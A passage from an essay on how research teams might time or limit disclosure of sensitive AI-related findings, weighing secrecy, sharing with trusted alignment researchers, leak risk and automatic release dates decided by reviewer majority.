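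The December secrecy still had costs. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Outsiders also can't check how serious the weaknesses are. The companies even withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, which would have shown how long the second team took to find what the first already knew. Two teams found such weaknesses within months, which suggests that a third could too, so secrecy may give defenders only a short time.

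### Limited sharing and timed release

Delaying publication helps when the team uses the time to learn something, when a trusted group uses it to do safety work, or when the finding becomes less useful to engineers as they move on to other kinds of models. Otherwise, a delay does little good, because it postpones both the paper's benefits and its harms without changing which is greater.

The team can combine the two approaches. Suppose it shares its finding with a group of alignment researchers and a few trusted engineers. The engineers try to use it to build a stronger model, and the team publishes after six months unless they succeed. In the earlier example, the group gets half the benefit that auditors in general would have had in those months, and the engineers catch 60% of dangerous findings. The policy is worth about 5.3, compared with 3.2 for publishing now and 4.1 for a year of equally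 good tests with no sharing.

A leak would spoil much of this advantage. If each of 20 members has a 1% chance of leaking the finding in any month, the chance that it stays private for six months is only 30%. In the example, an early leak would leave the team roughly where publishing at once would have, so the team loses little by trying to keep the finding private. The risk matters more if the team would otherwise never have published the finding, because any leak then does harm that the team could have avoided. Such a finding should go to fewer people or to nobody.

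The engineers in the group must also be able to keep what they learn out of their other work. Soares's network would ask its members to promise this, but an engineer can't easily forget an idea and may not notice when it influences a design. A retired engineer, or one whose employer builds small models for a narrow purpose, might be a safer choice than someone at a leading AI company.

A publication date works better if the paper is released automatically on that date. The team then has to justify further secrecy rather than release. Congress did something similar after the Second World War when it limited patent secrecy orders to a year, though an agency could renew them. Who can extend the delay matters as much as the date. A majority of reviewers should have to agree, because if any one of them can extend it, beneficial papers will be held back as they are under a veto.
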